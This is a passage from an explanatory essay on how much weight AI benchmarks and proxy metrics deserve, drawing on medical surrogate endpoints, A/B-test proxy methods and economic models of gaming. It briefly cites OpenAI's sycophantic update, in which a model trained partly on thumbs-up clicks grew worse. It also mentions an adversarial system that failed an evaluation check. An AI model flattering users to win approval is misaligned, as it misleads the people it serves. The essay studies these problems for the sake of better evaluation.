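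The models are now old, and Alaa and colleagues acknowledge that there may be better ways to match exam questions with patients. They offer the experiment as a proof of concept, and it shows that hospitals could run such checks.

Software offers a better measure of the outcome. SWE-bench Verified counts a problem as solved when the new code passes automated tests, but an open-source project adds code only if its maintainers, the people who run it, approve it. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 pieces of AI-written code, nearly all of which had passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written pieces that the projects had already accepted, and they weren't told which were which.

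The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human code, so a rejection did not always mean something was wrong. METR allowed for this by dividing the acceptance rates for AI code by 0.68. Even then, the rates were on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the code that passed the tests. Some of the rejected code was badly written, some broke other parts of the program, and some did not fix the problem. These results fit the human bottleneck that Demirer and colleagues saw in their release data.

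METR's correction assumes that maintainers never accept bad code, so if anything it overstates the agents' performance. Other features of the study put the agents at a disadvantage. Each agent had one attempt, while a human developer would normally revise the code after comments, and METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may be quite different now. METR also found weak evidence that benchmark scores were rising faster than acceptance rates, but the difference was no longer significant when METR included only models that were the best available at their release.

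METR objects to taking a score of 60% on the benchmark to mean that a model will solve 60% of real problems, but not to using the benchmark to compare models.

The 68% is also evidence that a measure closer to the goal can itself be noisy. If an evaluator had compared benchmark scores with single decisions by single maintainers, much of the disagreement would have come from the maintainers. An evaluator has to remove that noise before turning such a correlation into a weight.

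### What medicine learned from surrogate endpoints

All the evidence so far compares systems without changing them. But developers who give weight to a metric usually intend to change the system, and that change can break the metric's link with the goal, as in causal Goodhart. Medical researchers discovered this through patients' deaths.

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as a cholesterol level, that stands in for what patients care about, such as avoiding a heart attack. Researchers use surrogates because measuring deaths directly takes years and thousands of patients. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes the best-known failure of a surrogate. Patients with ventricular arrhythmias, a kind of irregular heartbeat, were more likely to die of heart disease, and a drug won approval because it reduced the arrhythmias. Later trials, most famously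 the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), linked the drug to a significantly higher risk of cardiac death.

Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. A treatment improves the marker, and a better marker goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. As an invented example, suppose half of untreated patients have frequent arrhythmias and a 10% risk of death, and the other half have a 4% risk, so the overall risk is 7%. A drug cuts the share with frequent arrhythmias from 50% to 20%, but it also separately damages the heart, which adds 5 percentage points to everyone's risk. The overall risk rises to 10.2% (0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 9%), even though the drug suppresses arrhythmias and arrhythmias still predict death among both treated and untreated patients.

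OpenAI's sycophantic update may be an example of this. Better answers probably get more thumbs-up clicks on average, but a model trained partly on those clicks still got worse.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set a stricter standard. As *Informed decision‐making* explains, he wanted a surrogate to be good enough that a test of whether a treatment affects the marker is also a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* gives his criterion as four conditions. The treatment has to affect the outcome, the treatment has to affect the marker, and the outcome has to depend on the marker. The last condition does most of the work. Among patients with the same value of the marker, the treatment must make no further difference to the outcome. If Z is the treatment, S the marker and T the outcome, then

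P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

The invented drug breaks this rule. Among patients with frequent arrhythmias, the risk is 10% without it and 15% with it.

For an AI system, the treatment is whatever a developer did to raise the score. Prentice's last condition then means that if two models have the same score, knowing how their developers raised it should not help predict which model will be more useful. Few benchmarks are likely to meet this condition. A point on MMLU from practice with its format, the kind of gain Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured, is probably worth less at work than a point from greater knowledge.

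A marker can meet Prentice's criterion for one drug and fail it for another, so a new training method would need a new check. According to *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process*, a marker that meets the criterion can still produce the surrogate paradox, because the analysis may leave out common causes of the marker and the outcome. For example, a treated patient with a steady heartbeat may be sicker than an untreated patient with an equally steady one, because the drug is hiding the illness. Comparing the two does not isolate the drug's effect. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a 2024 guideline, describes the criterion as important in theory but of limited use in practice.

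The usual method now is to compare many randomised trials. For each trial, researchers record how much the treatment changed the marker and how much it changed the outcome, then check whether the first change predicts the second. Each trial counts as one data point, even if it has 20,000 patients. The equivalent for AI would be a record of many separate changes to a system, each with its effect on the score and on users. Plotting models' scores against their usefulness is no substitute for this record, just as plotting patients' arrhythmias against their deaths was no substitute for trials.

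Refusing to use surrogates can also do harm. Doctors prescribed simvastatin to lower cholesterol for about five years before a trial showed that it prevented heart disease. Patients who had waited for that proof would have gone without a drug that worked.

### Checks that evaluators can and can't run

Any evaluator with a computing budget can already test reliability by running the same model several times and then changing the scaffold, host and memory limit one at a time. Checking content coverage requires experts and an agreed list of what the goal involves. This is feasible for medicine or programming but much harder for "safety".

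Comparing a metric with other tests now takes less computing. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours on high-end processors and published their data, so developers of a new benchmark need only run it on some of the same models. But few existing benchmarks have good evidence behind them, so a new test that agrees with an old one may have the same fault.

Evaluators can measure predictive validity wherever somebody already records outcomes, as code reviewers and hospitals do. Privacy is an obstacle in hospitals, so Alaa and colleagues suggest that hospitals could test public benchmarks against their own records and report only how well each benchmark did, without releasing patient data.

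AI developers can give the old and new versions of a model the same tasks, whereas a doctor can never see how the same patient would have fared both with and without a drug. Companies with millions of users can also randomise which version people get, and so collect the kind of evidence that medicine gets from trials. Outsiders mostly can't do this, so regulators and buyers depend on developers for the best evidence about the developers' own metrics.

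Data are scarcest when the harm is rare. If 2% of released systems caused a serious accident, 100 releases would yield two cases to learn from. If an audit had passed one of the two, the estimate of how often it passes unsafe systems would be 50%, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 99%. Evaluators can add cases by building systems with deliberate faults and testing whether the audit catches them, but they then have to argue that the planted faults resemble the ones nobody has found yet.

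## Calculating weights from past cases where the goal was observed

When the outcome is common enough to measure, an evaluator can look for past cases in which somebody recorded both the metric and the goal. Online companies have the longest records of this kind. They try out changes in A/B tests, showing the new version to one random group of users and the old version to another. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop of 26 specialists from platforms and universities. They say that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year. Each test estimates a change's effect on the metric and sometimes its effect on the goal.

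These companies use the term "north star metric" for their most direct measurement of the goal. For a subscription service, it might be the share of customers who stay. Most changes move that share so little that only a very large test can detect the effect. Clicks respond more, but the company cares less about them. With enough past tests, the company can calculate how much weight to give clicks.

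### Shrinkage

The calculations all rely on shrinkage, which means pulling a noisy estimate towards a prior value in proportion to its noise. Suppose past changes to a product altered the share of tasks that users finish by 0 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1 point. A new test shows a rise of 4 points, with a standard error of 2. A true effect of 4 points would be almost unheard of, while an error of 3 points is not unusual, so most of the rise is probably luck. If true effects and errors both follow a bell curve, the best estimate is

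m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (x − m).

Here m is the average past effect, τ is the standard deviation of true past effects, σ is the standard error of the new test and x is its result. The fraction is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, so the best estimate is a rise of 0.8 points. If the standard error were 0.5, the estimate would be 3.2 points. In the example of regressional Goodhart, where a 10-point lead came down to 5, τ equals σ.

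In *Improving Treatment Effect Estimators Through Experiment Splitting*, Coey and Cunningham (2019) split past experiments into parts and used how well one part predicted another to decide how much to shrink their estimates. The resulting estimates had 44% less squared error than unshrunk ones and 18% less than estimates from the James–Stein formula, a classic shrinkage method.

### Finding the latent correlation

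Shrinkage improves the estimate of a change's effect on the metric. To estimate its effect on the goal, the evaluator also needs the latent correlation, which is the correlation between changes in the metric and changes in the goal after removing measurement noise.

We can't observe the true changes, so the obvious substitute is to correlate the estimated changes across past tests. This can badly mislead us because the estimates for both metrics come from the same people. If one group has, by chance, more enthusiastic users, it will click more and stay longer even if the new version did nothing. Sigerson and colleagues describe a demonstration in which the users of past tests are reshuffled into random groups, so that no real effect is left, and the estimated "effects" on two metrics are still strongly correlated across tests.

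*Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the size of the problem with simulated data. True changes in the metric and the goal have a correlation of 0.2. The noise in the estimates has twice the variance of the true changes and a correlation of 0.7, so the estimated changes have a correlation of about (0.2 + 2 × 0.7)/3, or 0.53. The example is exaggerated, but many of the metrics in the paper's real data had noise correlations with the goal of about 0.6.

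Noise can even reverse the sign of a calculated weight. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which people who click more also tend to buy more, but changes that make a page more like clickbait raise clicks and reduce purchases. In small tests, the first pattern can outweigh the second and make clicks look like a good proxy for purchases.

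The main remedy is to subtract the noise. Covariance is correlation before dividing by the standard deviations, and the covariance of the estimated effects equals the covariance of the true effects plus that of the noise. A company with millions of users can measure the noise part accurately enough to subtract it. Bibaut and colleagues tried this on 96 comparisons at Netflix. When they cut each test to 1 million users, the slope relating the long-term metric to the short-term one was about 50% steeper than with 15 million. Subtracting the noise typically removed about 63% of the bias in the covariance. Another remedy is to split each test's users in two and estimate the effect on the metric from one half and the effect on the goal from the other, since chance variation in one half doesn't affect the other.

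In AI evaluation, by contrast, the observed correlation is often too low. A benchmark run on fixed tasks and a later trial with users share no people, so their errors should be independent, and independent errors push a correlation towards zero. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives an example in which the true squared correlation is 0.6. Real differences make up 80% of the variance in the benchmark changes and 50% of the variance in the user outcomes, so the observed squared correlation is only 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24. A team that relied on the observed figure might discard a good benchmark.

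### Combining several proxies

A metric with a high latent correlation is no use if a test can't measure it precisely. Tripuraneni and colleagues combine the two considerations in what they call proxy quality:

proxy quality = latent correlation / √(1 + noise ratio).

The noise ratio is the variance of the measurement error in the new test divided by the variance of true changes in the metric across tests. Proxy quality is the correlation between the measured change in the metric and the true change in the goal, which the team won't observe.

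The best metric can depend on the size of the test. Suppose metric A has a latent correlation of 0.8 and metric B has one of 0.5, and in a small test their noise ratios are 8 and 1. A's quality is 0.8/3, or 0.27, and B's is 0.35, so the team should use B. With 100 times as many users, the noise ratios fall to 0.08 and 0.01, and A becomes the better metric, with a quality of 0.77 compared with 0.50 for B.

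A team can usually do better by combining several metrics into a weighted sum, called a composite proxy, and choosing the weights that give it the highest quality. Mathematically, this is the same problem as choosing investments for the highest return at a given risk. A metric's covariance with the goal corresponds to a share's return, and the variance of the whole sum corresponds to risk. Adding a metric that always rises and falls with one already in the sum gains little, just as an investor gains little by buying two shares that always move together.

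Suppose three metrics have equal variance and each has a correlation of 0.5 with the goal. Two of them have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, and neither is correlated with the third. Equal weights would give the similar pair two-thirds of the total, but the weights that best predict the goal give the pair about 51% between them and the third metric 49%. Similarly, three coding tests whose scores rise and fall together would share roughly one test's weight. Past cases can't determine how much coding should matter compared with safety, because that is a question about goals.

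Tripuraneni and colleagues tested their method on 307 A/B tests from a large recommendation system, using three metrics that specialists had picked. They calculated weights on some of the tests and checked them on the rest. The composite had a proxy quality of 0.302, compared with 0.279 for an earlier method and 0.258 for the best single metric.

That is a small improvement. If effects follow bell curves centred on zero, as they roughly did here, the chance that a composite and the goal move in the same direction is ½ + arcsin(quality)/π. That chance is 59.8% for the new method, 59.0% for the earlier one and 58.3% for the single metric. These figures cover every test, including the many with tiny effects. Teams act mainly on clear results, which should be more reliable. The new method also had a higher proxy score, 0.666 against 0.611, even though the earlier method was built to maximise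 that score. The proxy score is the number of tests where proxy and north star both moved clearly in the same direction, minus the number where they moved in opposite directions, all divided by the number where the north star moved clearly.

Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2025) describe a later version of this method in *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*. The earlier version came from an overlapping team at Google. Zito and colleagues compared 70 metrics across more than 300 experiments. They found that the more often a metric showed a statistically significant effect (its sensitivity), the less closely its effects followed the long-term effects on the north star (its correlation). A set of weights is Pareto optimal if no other set does better on sensitivity or correlation without doing worse on the other. To find such sets, they divided the range of sensitivity into 14 bands and searched each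 band for the weights with the highest correlation. This produces several sets of weights, and people still have to choose among them.

Zito and colleagues then followed the chosen proxy through more than 500 experiments over six months. It showed significant effects 8.5 times as often as the short-term north star did. When the long-term north star moved clearly, the proxy detected this 72% of the time, against about 40% for the short-term north star, and it never clearly moved in the wrong direction. In other analyses it did so in under 1% of experiments. These results are impressive for practical use, but the method correlates noisy estimates, a flaw that Tripuraneni and colleagues set out to correct. Zito and colleagues also advise teams to try larger or longer tests before building a proxy, because a better test measures the north star itself.

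### When the goal takes years to arrive

A company can't learn weights from past experiments if it ended them all before the outcome was known. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019) instead use other data, on people whose early and late outcomes are both recorded, to fit a model that predicts the late outcome from the early ones. The weights are whatever the model gives each early outcome, and its prediction is called the surrogate index. They then apply the model to everyone in the new experiment and compare the average predictions for the treatment and control groups.

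The first six quarters of data from a job-training scheme in California would have been enough to estimate its effect on employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from the full nine years of data.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists the method's three assumptions. Assignment to the two groups must be random, at least among people with the same background characteristics. The early outcomes, together with those characteristics, must meet Prentice's condition. And early outcomes must predict late ones in the same way in both sets of data. At the workshop, many specialists doubted that their own platforms met such conditions. Heavy users click more now and stay longer later partly because they have more free time, so a model fitted to their behaviour will overstate the effect of clicks on how long users stay. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month advertising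 experiment at Pandora, a music service, in which estimates based on observation alone were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

A biased index can still lead to the right decision. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) concludes that faster testing at Netflix is worth some loss of reliability. According to Sigerson and colleagues, launch decisions after two weeks would have matched those after two months in 95% of the tests. However, two months isn't very long-term, and the decisions would usually match anyway if most changes are not worth launching at either date. The researchers also found that elaborate indices often did little better than measuring the goal early, and that managers distrusted a number when nobody could explain why it had moved.

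### Blending a proxy with a direct measurement

Often a company does observe the north star during a test, but too noisily to rely on it alone. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, calculates how much to trust each. The team adds the two estimated effects with weights that sum to 1 and launches the change if the total is significantly above zero. The best weights are those that bring the largest expected gain in the goal under this rule. For reasonably large tests they are very nearly

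A ∝ (Σ_X + (1 + z²) 2Ω/n)⁻¹ Γ.

A is the list of weights, with the proxy first and the north star last, and ∝ means we rescale them to add up to 1. Σ_X is the covariance matrix of true effects across past tests, a table with the variance of each metric's true effects on its diagonal and their covariances elsewhere. Ω is the covariance matrix of the two measurements among individual users, and n is the number of users in each group, so 2Ω/n is the noise in the test's estimates. The number z is how many standard errors above zero the total must be for a launch. Γ lists the covariance of each metric's true effects with the true effects on the north star. The exponent −1 means the matrix inverse.

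Chou's simulations use a proxy whose true effects have a standard deviation of 1 and a north star whose true effects have a standard deviation of 0.1. The latent correlation is 0.8, so their covariance is 0.08, and Γ is (0.08, 0.01). Among individual users the variances are 25 and 16 and the covariance is 8. With z = 1.645, the factor 1 + z² is 3.706. For 10,000 users per group, the matrix in brackets has 1.0185 and 0.0219 on its diagonal and 0.0859 in the other two places. Multiplying its inverse by Γ gives weights in the ratio of

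0.0219 × 0.08 − 0.0859 × 0.01 = 0.00089 for the proxy, to

1.0185 × 0.01 − 0.0859 × 0.08 = 0.00331 for the north star.

The proxy's share is 0.00089/0.00420, or 0.21. The table repeats the calculation for smaller and larger tests. It also gives the chance of launching a change that does nothing for the goal, calculated from the same values.

| Users per group | Weight on proxy | Weight on proxy if both metrics have the same spread of true effects | Useless change launched, proxy only | Useless change launched, blend |
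|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 28% | 28% |
| 10,000 | 0.21 | 0.73 | 42% | 27% |
| 100,000 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 48% | 10% |

The second and third columns describe the same decisions. In the third, we have multiplied the north star's values by ten, like converting centimetres to millimetres, so that its true effects also have a standard deviation of 1. At 10,000 users, the raw weight of 0.21 makes the proxy look minor, but in comparable units it has nearly three-quarters of the total weight. Anyone who publishes or copies a raw weight should state the units.

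The fourth column shows a danger in using the proxy alone. Some changes raise clicks without helping the goal. In a small test, noise often hides the extra clicks and the team doesn't launch. A larger test detects them more reliably, so the team launches more of the changes that don't help the goal, up to nearly half of them. Chou finds the same pattern at every latent correlation below 1. Collecting more data measures the proxy more precisely without bringing it closer to the goal, and the same is true of adding questions to a benchmark.

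A rule based only on the north star would hold the error at 5% in tests of every size, but it would miss many good changes. With 1,000 users per group, it would detect a change with a typical benefit (one standard deviation) only about 14% of the time, compared with 75% for the proxy. The blend catches more good changes but leads to more false launches in small tests.

To use the formula, a company estimates the noise from a sample of users and estimates the true covariances from past tests, using a subtraction or splitting method. It calculates the weights, drops any metric whose weight is negative, recalculates the weights for the rest, and rescales them to add up to 1. It then checks whether the test is large enough for the approximation. If not, it solves the full problem by computer.

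Chou applied this at Netflix to 15 A/B tests with 50 treatment arms, each arm being one version of a change. The goal metric was plays and the proxy was clicks. About 60% of the arms had a significant effect on clicks, compared with about 25% for plays. At the median size of about 5 million users per arm, the best blend put 52% of the weight on clicks. Below about 2 million users per arm it used only clicks, and at 25 million it put about 90% of the weight on plays.

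Chou reports that the blend had the highest expected return at every size. This was close to inevitable, because the method chooses the weights to maximise expected return and Chou calculated the return from the same estimates. New tests would be better evidence. The 52% weight on clicks is a raw weight in units that Netflix keeps confidential, so it doesn't mean clicks had about half the influence.

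Chou's method maximises the average gain in the goal, so a loss of one unit cancels a gain of one unit. That suits a streaming service that runs thousands of small tests. But if the harm from a bad release would be 30 times the benefit of a good one, a one-in-four chance of launching something useless or worse may be unacceptable, even if the average gain is positive.

### What counts as a past case for an AI system

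For an AI developer, a past case is a system change whose effects on both the score and users are known, which makes it the equivalent of a medical trial. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, gives the examples of new prompts, changes to how a system retrieves documents, and swaps of one model for another. Evidence that an automated judge agrees with human judges on single answers doesn't count as a past case.

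Schultzberg proves that a test score can meet even Prentice's condition within every past change and still give no information about whether the next change will help. A score can also predict the effect of every change perfectly without ever meeting the condition.

With a suitable record, a team can decide which changes to release on the score alone, which to drop, and which to send to an A/B test. Schultzberg's example is an AI agent that answers customers' questions. The score is the share of replies that a judge marks correct, and the goal is the share of customers whose problem is solved without human help or a second request within seven days. Past changes have moved the score by an average of 0.5 points (standard deviation 2) and the goal by an average of 0.05 points (standard deviation 0.3). The squared latent correlation is 0.6, and the score has a standard error of 1 point.

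Suppose a new prompt raises the score by 2 points. After shrinkage, the best prediction is that the goal will rise by 0.19 points, with a 19% chance that it will fall or stay the same. A team that accepts at most a 10% chance would release changes that raise the score by at least 2.94 points and reject those that lower it by at least 3.02. (A limit of 10% is the break-even risk when harm is nine times the benefit.) Under these rules, the team would release about 14% of changes and reject 6%. The other 80% would still need an A/B test, even though a latent correlation of nearly 0.8 is higher than many real benchmarks could be expected to have.

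Those figures assume that the team knows the correlation and the other values exactly. When Schultzberg simulated teams that had to estimate them, with a limit of 5% on harmful or useless releases, the average error rate stayed below the limit, but with 100 past cases, 20% of teams exceeded it without knowing. That share fell to 13% with 200 cases and 6% with 400, and the worst team had an error rate of 16.8%.

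Schultzberg also tried the method on real data from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the goal was clicks. Across 183 headline changes, the squared latent correlation was 0.023. The threshold for releasing a headline without a test was a gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale, so every headline went to an A/B test. That is the right result for a score so weakly related to the goal. It isn't evidence against automated judges in general, because this one rated clarity, which is different from what clicks measure.

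### Too few releases, and releases of a new kind

A hundred past cases is a modest number for a website, but a developer that released six models a year would need almost 17 years to collect that many. The calculation also needs at least as many cases as metrics, and far more for stable weights, so weights calculated for ten benchmarks from a dozen releases would be close to useless.

Developers can collect cases faster by testing versions that they never release. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), from a Microsoft team, covers 20 candidate models that went through full A/B tests with programmers. No relationship between an offline score and a user outcome passed a significance threshold adjusted for the number of comparisons, and one relationship changed sign between the two phases of the project. With 20 cases, a correlation has to exceed about 0.44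 to pass even the ordinary 5% threshold, so a useful score could have failed the stricter one. But Microsoft had no sound basis for calculating weights from this record, and the team relied on a mixture of offline scores, hands-on testing and A/B tests.

Some metrics may carry over to real use better than others. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) compares tools that look for faults in code, both on 50 fixed examples with expert answers and in everyday use on more than 500,000 proposed code changes. Rankings by precision, the share of a tool's comments that were worth making, agreed fairly well between the two settings, with a correlation of 0.69. Rankings by F1, which also counts the faults a tool missed, were nearly uncorrelated (−0.05). Because these results compare different tools, they can't supply weights for judging changes to one tool, but they suggest that a developer with little data might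 start with precision.

A benchmark can also become less representative of real use because people adapt to the model. If a new version handles long documents well, users will send it more long documents. A benchmark gives both versions the same questions, whereas in an A/B test each version gets the questions its own users choose to ask. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) concludes that nobody can predict the result of a live test from a fixed set of questions without knowing how each model changes what people ask.

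All these methods assume that the next case comes from the same population as the past ones. That assumption may hold for a while when only the prompt is adjusted, but it may fail for a model with a new training method or new abilities. Most specialists at the workshop agreed that an index works well only for the kind of experiment it came from, and that weights from experiments on notifications could mislead badly in experiments on ranking. They also said that a simple early measurement of the goal may do poorly when a product changes radically.

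Pooling different kinds of change can create a correlation between the score and the goal that doesn't exist within any one kind. Suppose prompt edits have small effects on both the score and the goal, new models have large effects on both, and the two effects are uncorrelated within each group. The pooled correlation will still look strong, because it mostly reflects the difference between new models and prompt edits. Schultzberg constructs a case like this in which the squared correlation is zero within each class and 0.81 overall. A team that used the pooled figures for the weaker class, with a limit of 5% on bad releases, would have an error rate of 10.6%. Zhu finds that release date explains about half the variation in the main factor behind benchmark scores, which is a reason to expect this problem in any record that covers several years of models.

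A new kind of model can also distort the measurement itself when another model is the judge. Suppose a judge recognises 95% of bad answers from both versions, but 90% of good answers from the old version and only 87% from the new one, perhaps because the style is unfamiliar. If the new version truly gives good answers 65% of the time, 2 points more than the old one, Schultzberg's formula shows that its measured score will be 0.25 points lower. Adding more questions would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

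Measuring part of the goal for each new model reduces this dependence on past cases. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, use a cheap automated judge for every answer and a more expensive, trusted judgement for a small sample. They use the sample to learn how to convert the automated scores into trusted ones, and to check whether a conversion learned on other systems still holds for the new one. With trusted judgements on 5% of answers, the method ranked pairs of systems correctly 99% of the time, at a fourteenth of the cost of using the trusted judgement throughout. An adversarial system failed the check, so the method gave no estimate of its level of quality. The approach is only as good as the trusted judgement, which may itself differ from what users need.

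A developer with a short record of past cases can still use that record if it shrinks the weights as well as the scores. Suppose its experts would give a benchmark a weight of 0.5 and think they could easily be wrong by 0.2. The estimate from a handful of past releases is 0.9, with a standard error of 0.4. The shrinkage fraction is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.16), or 0.2, so the weight should rise only to 0.58. If the next model is of a new kind, the standard error understates the uncertainty, and the weight should stay even closer to 0.5.

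## Setting weights when developers will work to raise the score

Weights calculated from past cases are forecasts based on what a change in a score has meant for the goal. Once developers know how a buyer, a leaderboard or a regulator will weigh a metric, they have a reason to raise it, and some ways of raising it do nothing for the goal. Weights that predict well can therefore be a bad basis for rewarding developers.

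*Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) gives the example of a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more. If the teacher then gives marks for asking questions, students will ask more of them, including pointless ones that hold up the class.

### How much weight survives gaming

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, work out how far to cut the weight on a score. In their model, a score is true quality plus gaming, and the amount of gaming equals a person's or company's gaming ability multiplied by the weight on the score. Their examples are borrowers and websites, but the same description fits AI developers whose systems are tested on a benchmark.

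Gaming does damage because some developers are better at it than others. If they all raised their scores by 5 points, the evaluator could subtract 5 points from each. When their abilities differ, the evaluator can't tell whether a high score comes from a good system or from a developer's skill at gaming.

Suppose data collected before developers had any reason to game a score support giving it a weight of 1. Once the evaluator announces that weight, developers start gaming the score, and it becomes less informative. The evaluator collects new data and lowers the weight, so developers game a little less. This repeats until the weight settles at 0.7, where new data support the weight already in use. Frankel and Kartik prove that the best weight is even lower, perhaps 0.6 in this example.

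The table shows a case that gives roughly their numbers. It assumes that quality and gaming ability are unrelated and that, at a weight of 1, gaming has 0.875 times the variance of quality. An evaluator who ignored the score and always guessed the average would have an error of 1.

| Weight in use | Weight that the resulting data support | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
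| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.27 |

Keeping the original weight is hardly better than ignoring the score. Most of the improvement comes from re-estimating the weight after developers have responded, and the further cut to 0.6 adds little. But re-estimating requires new measurements of the goal, which may be scarce.

Cutting the weight to 0.6 also works only if the evaluator commits to it in advance. Once the scores are in, the evaluator would do better to use 0.76, and developers who expect that will game the metric as much as they would at that weight. Competing buyers can't easily keep to the lower weight, because each would lose by using less information than its rivals. A leaderboard or regulator may be able to if its rule is hard to change.

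*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) tested weights of this kind on 1,557 people in Kenya. The researchers built an app that recorded how people used their phones and, much as some lenders do, used those records to guess things such as their income. Participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if, for example, the app guessed that they had a high income.

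The researchers first paid people to change particular habits, to find out how hard each was to fake. Outgoing messages and calls were easier to change than incoming ones, and texts were easier than calls. The average length of calls was easier to change than the variation in their length. They then calculated weights that allowed for these differences in difficulty. When participants learned how the formula worked, ordinary weights lost 23% of their predictive performance on average, while the adjusted weights lost about 8%.

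This is better evidence than a model alone, because people were trying to win real money. An AI developer has far more at stake and more ways to raise a score, and nobody can pay leading developers to reveal how hard each way is. But the experiment supports a middle course between trusting a metric and dropping it. Most metrics are somewhere between impossible and effortless to manipulate. As Björkegren and colleagues point out, including only the metrics that seem safe amounts to assuming that those are impossible to manipulate and all the others are effortless.

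### One measured task and one unmeasured task

A developer can also raise a score honestly and still make things worse, if the work takes effort away from something that nobody measures. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests left out. Both effects can occur at once, and the best weight for the score depends on their relative size.

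Suppose a developer works on both coding ability, which a benchmark measures, and reliability, which nothing measures. Let a₁ be the effort on coding and a₂ the effort on reliability, both counted from the level the developer would choose with no reward. A negative a₂ then means the developer works less on reliability than they would with no reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom stress that people do some work unrewarded. Rewarding one task can reduce the work they would otherwise have done on another.

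The developer's cost is

C = ½(a₁² + a₂²) + γa₁a₂.

γ measures how much the tasks compete. If it is positive, more work on coding makes further work on reliability harder, perhaps because both need the same engineers.

The evaluator puts a weight of v on the coding score, so the developer chooses the efforts that make va₁ − C as large as possible. At that point, a little more effort on either task costs exactly what it earns:

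a₁ + γa₂ = v, and

a₂ + γa₁ = 0.

The second equation gives a₂ = −γa₁, so each unit of extra work on coding takes γ units away from reliability. Putting this into the first equation gives a₁ = v/(1 − γ²).

If a unit of coding effort is worth w₁ to society and a unit of reliability effort is worth w₂, the net gain is

w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ − C = [(w₁ − γw₂)v − ½v²] / (1 − γ²).

This is largest when

v = w₁ − γw₂.

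The best weight is therefore the value of the measured task minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. With w₁ = 1, w₂ = 1.5 and γ = 0.5, the best weight is 0.25.

If an evaluator set the weight at 1, the full value of coding, the developer would put 1.33 more units of effort into coding and 0.67 fewer into reliability. Society would gain 1.33 from the coding, lose 1.00 from the reduced reliability and bear 0.67 in costs, for a net loss of 0.33. At a weight of 0.25, society would have a net gain of 0.04, and at any weight above 0.5 it would be better off without the benchmark. These losses occur even though the benchmark measures coding perfectly and nobody games it.

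The best weight reaches zero when γw₂ = w₁, which in this example means a reliability value of 2. Above that value, the formula gives a negative weight, which would reward low scores. But a developer can usually lower its own score without effort, so zero is the practical minimum. If γ is negative, work on one task makes the other easier, and the best weight is higher than the value of the benchmark's own task. With γ = −0.5, the best weight is 1.75. An evaluator who doesn't know whether capability work displaces reliability work or helps it can't tell whether the weight should be above or below 1.

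Noise lowers the weight further. If σ² is the variance of the noise in the score and r is how strongly the developer dislikes risk, Holmstrom and Milgrom's general formula becomes

v = (w₁ − γw₂) / [1 + rσ²(1 − γ²)].

With rσ² = 1, the weight in the example falls from 0.25 to 0.14.

They also describe an extreme case that may explain why home-renovation contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time. Suppose a builder will happily do a certain amount of work for a fixed fee and doesn't mind how that work is divided between tasks. Care is essential to the job, but the client can't measure it. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, would then lead the builder to put all that work into meeting the deadline, so the best bonus is zero, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

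AI developers are unlikely to respond that sharply, partly because different people work on different tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend putting the easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another. A developer following this advice might reward its coding team for benchmark scores and pay its reliability team a fixed salary. The two teams would still compete for computing power and over release dates, so dividing the work would reduce γ, but not to zero.

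### Weights for benchmark items

Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, extend this model to a benchmark with many items, or individual test questions. Most benchmarks weight their items equally. Haupt and colleagues derive the weights that would bring society the largest net gain once the developer has responded:

v* = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw.

Here v* is the list of best weights, and w lists how much society values a one-point rise on each item. M is a table of improvability, or how much a developer can raise a score for a given cost. Its diagonal entries give how much the developer will raise each item per unit of weight on it, and its other entries give how much work on one item also raises or lowers another. Σ is the covariance matrix of the random variation in scores, and r is again the developer's dislike of risk.

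The derivation repeats the two-task argument. Let A be a table of how much each activity, such as fine-tuning, raises each item, and let C be a table of what the activities cost. Faced with weights v, the developer chooses efforts C⁻¹Aᵀv, where ᵀ means that rows and columns change places. The scores then rise by Mv, where M = AC⁻¹Aᵀ, at a cost of ½vᵀMv. Society's net gain is

wᵀMv − ½vᵀMv − ½r vᵀΣv,

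and the formula gives the v that makes this largest.

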